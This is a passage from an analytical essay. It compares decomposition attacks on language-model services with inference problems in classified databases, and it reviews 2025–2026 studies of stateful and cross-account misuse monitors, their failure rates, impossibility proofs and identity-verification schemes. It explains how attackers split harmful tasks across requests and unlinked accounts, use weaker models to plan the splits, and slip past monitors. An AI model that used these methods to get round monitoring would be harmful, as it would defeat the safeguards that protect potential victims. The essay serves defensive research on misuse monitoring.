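A few authors have noticed such resemblances. Glukhov and colleagues compare filters that check single answers with early attempts to protect personal data by deleting names from records. Those attempts failed because people could still use unusual combinations of details, along with other sources, to recognise individuals. Differential privacy was the response, and Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change in AI safety. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), which measures what outsiders can infer from the public traces of a person or organisation, cites the database inference problem as a precedent. It also cites a 1951 case in which most of a classified list of military units was reproduced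 from public sources alone. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents can together reach a forbidden ability that neither can reach alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

None of these works compares harmful requests with classified databases point by point, so the last column here goes beyond what any of them claims:

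| Feature | Classified database | Language-model service | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Each answer is within the user's clearance | Each answer is within the provider's rules | Same problem |
| Source of harm | The combination | The combination | Same problem |
| Outside knowledge | Invisible to the system | Invisible to the system | Same problem |
| Collusion | Users can pool answers | Users can pool answers | Same problem |
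| Cost of blocking parts | Staff lose data they need | Honest users lose ordinary help | Same problem |
| What needs protection | Facts about a finite store of data | Kinds of harm, with no complete list | Harder |
| Users | Known employees, mostly with clearances | Mostly unvetted, sometimes anonymous | Harder |
| Other sources of a missing part | Few, if the part is secret | Other models and the web | Harder |
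| Kind of harm | Someone learns a fact | Often, someone can do something new | Harder to define, sometimes easier to stop |
| What a monitor can use | Labels, table designs, counts | The meaning of requests | Easier |
| What the attacker needs | Often a few simple queries | A workable plan and a way to assemble the parts | Easier, but decreasingly so |
| After detection | The secret is already out | The task may be unfinished | Easier |

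### The cost to honest users

Of the features the two problems share, researchers have measured the burden on honest users most directly. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse as a whole, although a model will write each piece separately. They also generated 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. An attacker needs every piece, so a provider can stop a task by refusing only one, ideally the one that honest users request least. A provider that did this for all 91 tasks would refuse 1,998 of the harmless requests, or 17.5 per cent. If it stopped only the quarter of tasks that required refusing the fewest harmless requests, it would refuse 2.2 per cent.

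This is in effect Lin's method of withholding an item from every sensitive set, although the precedents Sun and colleagues discuss are intrusion detection and fake accounts, not classified databases. It works here too, no matter how many accounts an attacker uses.

The percentages depend on how many harmless requests the researchers generated for each piece, so they do not predict what share of honest requests a real service would refuse. Most real requests would have nothing to do with these pieces. If one honest request in a hundred asked for one of them, refusing 17.5 per cent of those would affect fewer than two honest requests in a thousand. But the refusals would mainly affect programmers whose legitimate work resembles the attacker's.

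A provider would prefer to refuse only the people who will combine the pieces, but it cannot identify them, just as a database could not detect two employees comparing notes. Two accounts that each request a different piece may belong to strangers or to the same person, and Sun and colleagues prove that a provider cannot tell which from the requests alone.

### Why the language-model problem is harder

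Lin's method requires a list of the sensitive sets. A database officer could at least try to write one, because the database held a finite number of items and the agency knew roughly which facts it wanted to hide. Sun and colleagues gave the defences in their study a similar advantage by fixing a catalogue of tasks and the pieces each one needs. A real provider has a policy that forbids certain kinds of harm, but no complete list of the ways to cause them. Even the army's classification guides, which were too general for database designers, dealt with particular information that the army held.

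The same harm can also take endless forms, whereas a database designer protecting one employee's salary had a single value to hide. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call a program dangerous if it behaves exactly like some given harmful program. Infinitely many programs do, and no procedure can predict for every agent whether it will run one. If the agent has limited memory and running time, the question is answerable in principle, but it is PSPACE-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. Like the earlier argument from Rice's theorem, this concerns the worst case and does not show how often a practical filter would fail.

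The users also differ. Ashby and colleagues distinguished their subject, in which the users were insiders, from operations security, which is meant to stop outsiders from inferring secrets from harmless signs of activity. By that distinction, a public chatbot is closer to operations security, since its provider knows little about most of its users. Ashby and colleagues also noted that disclosing classified information can lead to prison, and that an employee who breaks an informal need-to-know rule may be fired or sued. A chatbot user who loses an account can often open another, so Jajodia's hope that keeping histories would deter attackers makes more sense for people with a job and a clearance to lose.

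Withholding a part also achieves less when the user can get it elsewhere. An agency that raises the label on an unpublished record may be the only source of it, but the parts of a harmful task are usually ordinary help, which other companies' models, downloadable models and the web also provide. If the tutoring service stops outlining essays, the student can get an outline from another chatbot and come back for the list of sources. A provider's refusals may therefore protect very little unless its model can do something the alternatives cannot.

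Finally, a database secret is a fact, whereas many of the harms that providers worry about are things a person becomes able to do or an agent does for them. Measures of what someone has learned can miss these harms. For example, a person can run a program that a model wrote without understanding it, and so gain a new ability while learning almost nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore tested whether the pieces worked together rather than what the attacker had learned.

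### What providers can do that database designers could not

The tools of the 1990s used labels, column names and handwritten rules, and a person had to judge what a connection between two tables revealed. A language model can attempt such judgements itself, and can recognise a request however the user words it.

Sun and colleagues tested how well this works. Five of the eight scoring methods they compared ranked a request for one of the pieces above an unrelated request 97 to 99 per cent of the time. One of the five looked only at words and short sequences of characters, so the unrelated requests may have been easy to spot. Judging combinations was harder. When asked whether small sets of requests would complete a task, a language model ranked a complete set above an incomplete one about 76 per cent of the time. Catching every complete set meant also flagging 48 per cent of the incomplete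 ones. That is too many for automatic refusals, but a provider could use the scores to choose which cases to review.

Splitting a harmful request also takes more work than using a tracker on a database, which needed only a few queries and some subtraction. Glukhov and colleagues had already cautioned that a user must know how the parts fit together. In the study by Sun and colleagues, a downloadable model with its refusals removed planned how to split 491 tasks. All the plans had the right form, but only 262 produced pieces that worked and fitted together. The model had one attempt at each task and could not revise its requests after seeing the answers, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

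*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also found that success depends on how well the question is split, with more and smaller questions improving the results. But when the target model would answer the whole question directly, splitting it made the answers worse. Refusing the whole task therefore has a modest benefit, because an attacker who has to split it gets less out of the model than an honest user would.

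This advantage is shrinking as downloadable models improve. Researchers in the same study trained a model to split tasks better using only harmless examples, so they could learn from stronger models without triggering refusals. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, on a set of difficult computer security exercises. The model solved none of them alone, but it solved 37 to 40 per cent when it planned the work and gave pieces to copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task. An attacker who cannot plan a split may therefore be able to use a free model to do it.

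The provider's last advantage is that it may have time to stop a task that an agent carries out over hours or days. If it suspends the account before the final piece is ready, the attacker may have nothing that works. But once a LOW user has inferred a secret, dismissing the user does not make it secret again, and a provider likewise cannot take back a dangerous fact that someone has learned from a chatbot.

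When detection happens therefore matters as much as whether it happens. Brown and colleagues found that an ordinary monitor typically caught an attack split up within one conversation while the attacker was still gaining access. An attacker using separate accounts could carry out nearly the whole attack before the monitor caught it. Even so, delaying an attack can give the intended victim time to repair a weakness, whereas a database rule that only delayed the loss of a secret had usually failed.

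### A few links or an amount of help

A provider's options for dealing with harmful combinations depend partly on whether the combinations resemble data association or cardinal aggregation. Database designers could protect a link between two items, but they never found a reliable way to limit how many items a user could collect. The recent papers do not use this distinction, so the answer has to come from their examples.

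Some of the examples look like data association. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. One skill may read files and another may send data over the internet. Each passes a check for leaks on its own, but an agent with both could send private files to a stranger. The check forbids this combination and nine others. The paper's solution is to apply the check to all the skills installed on an agent together.

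Spera offers a more general version. If someone can list all the abilities and the rules for combining them, a program can work out the smallest dangerous combinations once and then check any new set of abilities against them. Rules for combining abilities are common in ordinary work. In 900 records of agents using several tools, 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed two or more things at once, although this does not show how many such steps are dangerous.

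These checks work because the parts come together inside a system that its owner controls. The usual remedy for data association is to hide the link between the parts, but a provider cannot do this when a user combines the answers outside its system. A HIGH table can hide which salary belongs to which employee because the organisation holds that information and a LOW user does not. A student joins the parts of an essay using general knowledge of how essays work, which the student may already have and any tutor will explain. The provider can still use Lin's method of refusing one of the parts, but that works only if the attacker needs that part.

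Often no single part of a split request is essential. A student who wants an essay can use one source instead of another, and ten suggestions help more than five. This is closer to cardinal aggregation, and the provider has to decide how much help is too much. Ashby and colleagues could not say how many employees' degrees would reveal a company's secret technologies, but they could count employees, whereas there is no agreed unit for measuring a language model's help.

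*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) used language models to judge how much splitting helped an attacker. It cautions that its main scores are only relative, that the others depend on the judge and the marking scheme, and that some pairs of judges agreed poorly. Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage in bits, but they could do so only because each of their test questions had a fixed set of possible answers.

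Many harmful tasks probably have both aspects. Ashby and colleagues advised designers to break a collection that has both into parts and protect each by the appropriate method. A provider that followed this advice would block a short list of dangerous combinations wherever it runs the agent, and elsewhere would watch how much related help people collect. For a general chatbot, more parts are likely to need the second method, because one piece of advice can often replace another. If so, most of the problem is the kind that database researchers could not solve. People outside the companies cannot easily check this, because even measuring how often people split requests would require private usage logs, as *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* points out.

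### Why a privacy budget does not transfer

Differential privacy limits how much a database's answers reveal in total, and when all users share a single budget, they gain nothing by colluding. Glukhov and colleagues used differential privacy as a model for their own limit on leakage. But their limit covers a fixed number of questions from one attacker, and they do not say how a service could share it among all its users. Sharing it would be difficult for several reasons that follow from how a privacy budget works.

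Differential privacy limits how much one record can change an answer, so it doesn't protect facts that appear in many records. The date of a treaty appears in thousands of books, and removing any one of them from a model's training data would hardly affect the date the model gives. A model could therefore satisfy the definition and still give the quiz answer that the tutoring service wants to withhold. The same problem applies to most dangerous knowledge, which also doesn't depend on any single record.

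Glukhov and colleagues avoid this by limiting what users learn about a forbidden answer, whatever its source. But the provider has to estimate what attackers already believe, which differential privacy doesn't require.

Adding noise to answers is also less useful for language models than for databases, because a student who believes a treaty date that is wrong by ten years is worse off than one who gets a refusal. Withholding whole answers at random, as Glukhov and colleagues proposed, avoids that problem but leaves honest users with few real answers once the limit on leaked information has to cover many questions.

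A budget shared by everyone would run out almost at once. Suppose a provider lets all its users together learn at most 1 bit about the answer to the quiz question, and each related history question gives away a thousandth of a bit. Even if the leakage simply adds up, the budget lasts for 1,000 answers. On a service with a million students, those doing honest homework could use it up in a morning. The service would then have to refuse everyone's related questions permanently, because people can keep what they have learned. Giving each student a separate budget would keep the service open, but students could pool their answers again.

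The budget also would not cover what other companies' models reveal. Few organisations hold records on any one hospital patient, but almost any capable model can answer a history question.

The older methods still suit one kind of language-model service, in which the model translates people's questions into database queries. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) describes attacks on such systems that were already known in 1979, including asking for several group totals and comparing them. It also describes users who hide revealing questions among harmless ones. The model queries an ordinary database with a finite number of records about people. The database's owner can add noise to statistical answers and count every answer against one privacy budget, whoever asks and however the model phrases the query.

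## Monitoring across requests and accounts, 2025 and 2026

A provider that cannot limit its answers with a privacy budget can still track what they provide in combination. A stateful monitor groups requests that may belong to the same task, records what the answers have provided so far, and decides whether to release the next one. LOCK Data Views and the per-user accounts of the 1990s worked in much the same way, but they counted files or records, while a monitor for a language model has to judge what a set of requests means.

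On the tutoring service, a monitor might let a student have an outline and a list of sources, then refuse to improve the paragraph that would complete a graded essay. Whether this works depends largely on how the monitor groups requests. If the student uses two accounts and the monitor treats them as two people, neither appears to have a complete essay. A monitor that groups the requests of a whole class writing on the same topic may refuse a student who has asked only for the title of a book. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks spread over several messages, therefore recommends that researchers state how much of the traffic a monitor observes and how early the harmful goal becomes recognisable in it.

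### Following one user or one conversation

Monitoring is easiest when a user keeps to one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on this case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a later version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. They needed questions that strong models refuse and weak models cannot answer, because an attacker has no reason to split any others. Only about 1 per cent of their 4,800 generated candidates passed every filter, leaving 50 biology questions, and they added some on computer security. A model then split these questions into smaller ones. For comparison, it also split questions from an older set on similar subjects, which two strong models had answered more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

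Researchers often score a detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a standard stateless filter, scored 0.60 on single pieces, and 0.76 after further training on examples of the same attack.

Their stateful monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model judge them together. The researchers tested it on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. With the small trained filter as the judge, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. At 0.86, the monitor would still rank an honest user as more suspicious than an attacker about one time in seven. The monitor adds only one model call and a little storage.

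Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because a run of harmless questions soon pushes the early steps of an attack out of a short history. But false alarms rose considerably when most of an attacker's requests were harmless. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account.

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues took a similar approach in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). After each new request, their monitor checks whether all the user's requests so far add up to a harmful task. They also built a set of 4,641 split tasks to test it. The tasks for agents each have between three and thirteen requests. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise. Later researchers have used both the monitor and the tasks for comparison,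 and their results varied greatly depending on whether the monitor could identify which requests belonged together.

A monitor that reads only requests has another weakness, because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on how much the answers give away. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate that also reads each answer after the model has written it and before the user receives it. They define the right moment to intervene as

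t* = the first turn t at which Suff(x<sub>t</sub>, g) = 1.

Here g is the harmful goal and x<sub>t</sub> is the conversation so far, including the new request and the proposed answer. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve the goal with that information. A monitor that blocks before t* withholds help that was not yet dangerous, while one that blocks after t* acts when the user already has enough information to achieve the goal. Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate with separate penalties for stopping too early, stopping too late and stopping an honest user.

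Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and computer security, and the harmless ones used much the same technical vocabulary. They report that TurnGate detected substantially more attacks than existing monitors while refusing few harmless conversations, and that it also worked on attack methods and models it had not been trained on. TurnGate is a small model, with four billion parameters, but it delays the answer, because a provider has to hold back the text until the check is complete or risk showing the beginning of an answer that it then blocks. The labels also depend on an automated judge to decide when a conversation contains enough information to be harmful, and people find it hard to agree on that even for an essay.

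Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, looked more closely at when monitors raise an alarm. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from Chen and colleagues' set and had a language model act them out as conversations with an agent. With variants and a second type of attack, the benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In each harmful one, they marked the window from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the goal. They checked whether each monitor raised its first alarm inside that window.

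These are the results for split tasks when a monitor may raise false alarms on at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, judging the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
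| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |
| Requests and tool results, using one of Chen and colleagues' prompts | 94% | 14% |

The monitors missed the window mostly because they raised the alarm too soon, often over a preparatory step. An early alarm still stops an attack, so the second column measures disruption to users more than failure to stop attacks. The figures in that column are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the best alarm threshold using the same data they tested on. When they set the threshold beforehand, the rates fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

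The monitor that read one message at a time did surprisingly well. In many of these transcripts the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the final one, so there was less to piece together than in a chat where each answer is harmless. The second type of attack was prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions that the agent obeys as if they came from its user. The monitor that judged requests together scored 0.96 on split tasks but 0.52 on injections, hardly better than guessing. Judging the agent's actions raised the injection score to 0.985 and barely lowered the score on split tasks.

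The monitors that judge the agent's current message or action make one model call for each of the agent's messages, and the one that quotes passages makes two. The one that judges the requests together makes a call for every message in the conversation, whoever sent it. False alarms would be a greater burden than these calls. At the 10 per cent limit, a service with a million harmless conversations a day could have to review or stop 100,000 of them. The monitors also responded to the subject of a conversation even when no harm followed. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of the conversations in which the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating the high detection scores as evidence that such monitors are ready to control real traffic.

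### Searching all the traffic at once

A provider that cannot rely on accounts can compare each request with earlier requests from all users. Bowen Sun, who led the study of 91 programming tasks split across unlinked accounts, had earlier built a monitor for this purpose. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the traffic as one anonymous stream, with no names, addresses or sessions linking requests.

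TwinGate converts each request into two lists of numbers. The first represents the request's literal meaning. The second comes from a model trained to give similar numbers to pieces of the same harmful task, even if one piece is about wiring and another about insurance. If a request is nearly the same as an earlier one, TwinGate reuses its earlier decision. Otherwise it compares the second list with those of all earlier requests, and refuses the new request if any is close enough. The first piece of an attack normally gets through, because TwinGate has no earlier piece to match it with.

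The researchers assembled 3.62 million requests, including pieces of about 251,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. On tasks kept out of the training data, TwinGate refused at least one piece of more than 76 per cent of the harmful tasks and fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. Its first refusal came on average between the second and third pieces. Detection fell to 73 per cent when TwinGate needed two matching earlier requests instead of one before refusing, and to 51 per cent when it needed three. A version of the sequential monitor refused more than 10 per cent of harmless requests, but it was designed to follow one user, and the test did not identify who sent each request.

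On one server with four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second and completed 99 per cent of checks in less than 0.3 seconds. Simulated attackers who knew exactly how it worked succeeded at most 18 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent without a defence. But even an error rate of 0.2 per cent could cause a service that receives ten million requests a day to refuse 20,000 harmless ones.

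A single processor could hold about six million past requests before the checks slowed down sharply. The researchers also considered keeping users' requests indefinitely a breach of privacy principles. For both reasons, they merged similar old requests into one entry. Detection held up well when the store was a quarter of the size of the traffic, but deteriorated below about 15 per cent. A patient attacker can try to spread requests over a longer period than the store covers, just as an employee could collect a directory over a longer period than a log covered.

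Brown and colleagues showed in a 2026 study that attacks spread over separate accounts escape an ordinary monitor for longer. They proposed a slower but more discriminating check. An ordinary monitor first scores each request by itself. The system then places the request in a cluster with similar ones from other accounts and keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. If one request looks suspicious enough, or the highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review even if none would alone.

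The researchers hid 50 attacks on computer security exercises in ordinary records of agents writing code and using websites:

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | about 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

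About 99 per cent of requests had almost no extra delay, because few needed the second review. But the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a public service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that an attack could be scattered over several neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also unexpectedly caught many people who were trying to trick a model into answering directly, because such people tend to reuse their wording across accounts. Brown and colleagues concluded that their monitor helps against distributed attacks but does not solve the problem.

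Most of the honest users in these tests were doing something unrelated to the attacks, so a monitor can succeed by recognising an unusual subject. Finding the attacker among honest users who want the same pieces would be much harder.

### Two worlds with the same requests

In their August 2026 study of unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues proved that no monitor can always make this distinction from the requests. Suppose three accounts on the tutoring service ask about the same topic. One requests an outline, one a list of sources and one advice on an opening paragraph. These requests could come from a single student who controls all three accounts and combines the answers into a graded essay, or from three classmates who each use the one answer they received and write the rest themselves.

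Everything the service can observe, including the wording, order, times and account details, is the same in both worlds, so any rule based on those observations must make the same decisions in both. This also holds for a rule that involves chance, given the same random numbers. If the rule releases all three answers, the student in the first world has an essay, while nobody in the second world does. If it refuses one answer to prevent the essay, it also refuses an honest classmate in the second world.

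More computing power does not help, because drafting answers, summarising the history, calculating suspicion scores and retraining the model on the traffic all start from the same requests and give the same results in both worlds. TurnGate reads the proposed answer, which shows what the provider is about to release but not who will combine it with what.

This part of the proof assumes only that nothing the provider observes depends on whether one person gets all the answers. A careless attacker may break that condition by paying for all three accounts with one card. Sun and colleagues let the defender use every such link, and assumed only that an attacker can also open unlinked accounts.

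### How honest requests decide the outcome

The two worlds show that a provider cannot be certain, but it might still do well on average. To find out how well, Sun and colleagues imagined an ideal defender that knows which piece each request would supply, remembers everything and has unlimited computing power. They first assumed that the attacker requests each piece only once.

Let D be the number of honest requests that a provider would refuse by withholding the least-requested piece of every harmful task, which was 1,998 out of 11,393 in their data. Let B be the average number that it is willing to refuse. If honest and attacking requests for a piece look alike, the lowest rate of successful attacks on the task the provider protects worst is

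1 − B / D,

or zero if B is larger than D. A provider that refuses at most 1 per cent of the honest requests for the pieces can refuse about 114, so at least 94 per cent of attacks succeed. The provider reaches this limit by deciding at random, once for a whole attack, either to refuse the least-requested piece of every task or to refuse nothing.

The provider can refuse far fewer honest requests if it can recognise honest users. Suppose the people who regularly ask for a certain piece always use the same familiar accounts, while the attacker uses a new one. The provider can then refuse the first request for that piece from any unfamiliar account. In the most favourable arrangement tested, this rule stopped every attack and refused only about 0.8 per cent of the honest requests for the pieces. If every honest user also uses a new account, the share refused rises back to 17.5 per cent.

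Sun and colleagues also tried 1,800 arrangements in between. In one large group of random arrangements, with the limit at 1 per cent, the typical attack success rate was 80 per cent, and nine in ten arrangements gave rates between 36 and 91 per cent. The arrangements are hypothetical, and nobody outside the providers knows which of them a real service resembles. A company's internal assistant, with the same employees every day, is probably close to the favourable end. A public tutoring service, which gains new students every week, would have to turn many of them away.

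Even in the favourable case, attacks can succeed if the attacker can try again after a refusal. At the same 1 per cent limit, the rate of successful attacks rises from zero to 37 per cent with two attempts at each piece, and to 92 per cent with sixteen. The provider gains no comparable advantage from refusals, because it never finds out whether it refused an attacker or an honest user.

Part of this rise comes from how the researchers count refusals. An honest person who retries and is refused again adds to the total, which uses up the limit faster. If the provider counted only honest people who never got an answer, the ideal defender's limit would be the same for any number of attempts. But to reach that limit, the defender would have to refuse the chosen piece every time, however the user worded the request, and the practical monitors in the experiments did not manage this.

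### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To compare real monitors with the ideal one, the researchers used the same tasks and honest requests, and added 1.5 million ordinary requests for unrelated help. A policy was acceptable if it refused at most 1 per cent of the honest requests for the pieces and at most 0.5 per cent of the unrelated ones. The researchers also rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that no policy could succeed by recognising a writing style.

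They set the alarm thresholds on one group of tasks and tested the policies on 21 others. With one attempt at each piece, the results were as follows:

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests for the pieces refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a stateless filter | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
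| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts, after Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary, after Chen and colleagues | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Model that compares the history with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Record of what each request would supply, judged by a model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching each request to the nearest known piece | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
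| Exact knowledge of the pieces, one record for everyone | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

The three practical policies that stopped the most attacks all exceeded the 1 per cent limit. The best practical policy within both limits stopped fewer than 3 per cent of attacks. No acceptable policy was reliably more likely to refuse an attacker's request than an honest request for the same piece.

The researchers gave the last policy information that no provider has, namely exactly which piece each request would supply. When it kept one record for all accounts, it stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the honest requests. Keeping a separate record for each account eliminated those refusals, but the policy then stopped no attacks because the attacker used a new account each time. Designers of classified databases faced the same choice between one log for all users and a log for each. When the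 researchers also identified which accounts would pool their answers, a policy could stop every attack without refusing anyone else.

A second test used 23 tasks of kinds that were new to the policies. At least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded against every policy that kept within both limits. When honest requests for the pieces were most common and the attacker could try each piece twice, every attack succeeded. Fewer attacks succeeded when the pieces were ones that few honest people want. With only one honest request for each attacking one, 40 per cent of attacks succeeded against the running summary on the first attempt, and 84 per cent succeeded when the attacker had five attempts.

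The experiment could also show a defence working. Under some arrangements of the traffic, the policy that matched requests to known pieces stopped every attack on the first attempt within both limits, but nearly 99 per cent of attacks succeeded after one retry.

These figures probably understate how well some of the practical monitors can work. The researchers adapted each one to the same information, and the four that use a language model as a judge all used a small one, with two billion parameters, because a larger one would have cost too much. At settings that kept it within the 1 per cent limit, TwinGate refused between 43 and 63 per cent of unrelated requests, whereas in its developers' own test it refused fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. The public version cut long requests short, and the traffic was unlike its training data, which may explain some of the difference. A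 better judge would recognise the pieces more accurately, but the results for the policy with exact knowledge show that accurate recognition is not enough.

The honest requests came from a language model, and all of them began with the same 162 characters of introductory text, which the attackers' pieces lacked. Several policies told the two apart almost perfectly, but did about as well as guessing once the researchers deleted that text. The tasks were also synthetic programming exercises. The experiment shows how monitors fail under these conditions, but it cannot show how often the conditions occur, and there are no public data on how often real people combine answers from several accounts.

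The exact formula needs more assumptions than the argument about two worlds. The attacker must need every piece on a fixed list and have no other way to get those pieces, each request must count towards only one task, and the provider must have no way to tell honest requests for a piece from attacking ones. Some departures from these assumptions help the defender. For example, if several harmful tasks need the same piece, one refusal can disrupt all of them.

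### Account bans, identity checks and verified access

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the requests, or some control over what happens to the answers. That evidence could be reliable links between accounts, a user's reputation, payments, or digital credentials that confirm something about a person without revealing who they are. Limits on the number of requests, or a cost for each new account, would make repeated attempts harder. A provider could also grant permission for particular kinds of work, restrict an agent's tools, or keep its work inside a closed environment that the pieces cannot easily leave.

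Providers already ban accounts, as Anthropic did after detecting the 2025 espionage campaign. A ban stops the user's current work, but it has little lasting effect if a new account is free. Identity checks are meant to make bans more effective. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the consultancy Forrester, describes a rule that organisations must verify themselves before using OpenAI's newest models. Forrester expected developers to have to show government photo identification from a permitted country and prove that they belong to the organisation. It also expected the rule to tie each developer to a single organisation, which would give OpenAI some of the links between accounts that the proof assumes are missing.

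OpenAI applies stricter checks to people who want its most capable models for computer security. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company later added higher access levels for people and organisations willing to do more to prove that they work in defence. OpenAI argues in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders in general should have advanced abilities, but that access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards. The first participants included teams that maintain open-source software, vulnerability researchers and large companies.

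Individual members must pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check, the procedure banks use to establish who their clients are. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from 1 September 2026 they must also log in with a passkey held on a physical device. Members who do not comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with ordinary access. The device guards against an outsider taking over an honest user's verified account, which is more worth stealing than an ordinary one. Ross Anderson had pointed out the same risk of account takeover for statistical databases.

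Verified access in effect restores the security clearance. The provider can refuse a dangerous piece to ordinary accounts and release it to people it has checked, much as an agency restricts a record by labeling it HIGH. This greatly reduces the drawback of Lin's method, because the specialists who most need the piece can still get it. It also makes new accounts harder to obtain, so the assumption behind the worst of Sun and colleagues' results is less likely to hold.

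The case for such a scheme in biology is similar. In the 2025 benchmark, a standard filter could hardly tell pieces of refused biology and security questions from pieces of questions that models answer freely, so a stricter filter would mostly hinder researchers. A provider that knows a request comes from a vaccine laboratory has a reason to answer it, which it could not get from the wording alone.

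An identity check establishes who holds an account, but not where the answers go. Two verified researchers can still share answers, and one can pass a result to someone who would never have qualified. Their requests look the same whether or not they do this. With the check, the provider can hold someone responsible afterwards, which puts it closer to the position of a classified database's operator, whose users had jobs and clearances to lose. The same piece of information may also be available from another company's model without identification.

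These checks require people to give up some privacy. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism and point out that its false alarms can interrupt harmless conversations or send them to human reviewers. A monitor that covers many accounts has to keep and compare the requests of people who have done nothing suspicious. If it also links those requests to government identification, a leak would expose users' identities along with their requests, which may include questions about their health or their employer's security weaknesses. Credentials that prove only that one person holds one account would reduce this risk, but the provider could not use them to check whether that person works in defence.

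Verification also excludes people for reasons unrelated to their intentions. An independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a developer may live in a country whose documents the provider does not accept. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions along with the passkey rule. A hospital's security team in a restricted jurisdiction would have to defend its systems with the ordinary models, while a well-funded attacker might be able to recruit someone whose documents the provider accepts.
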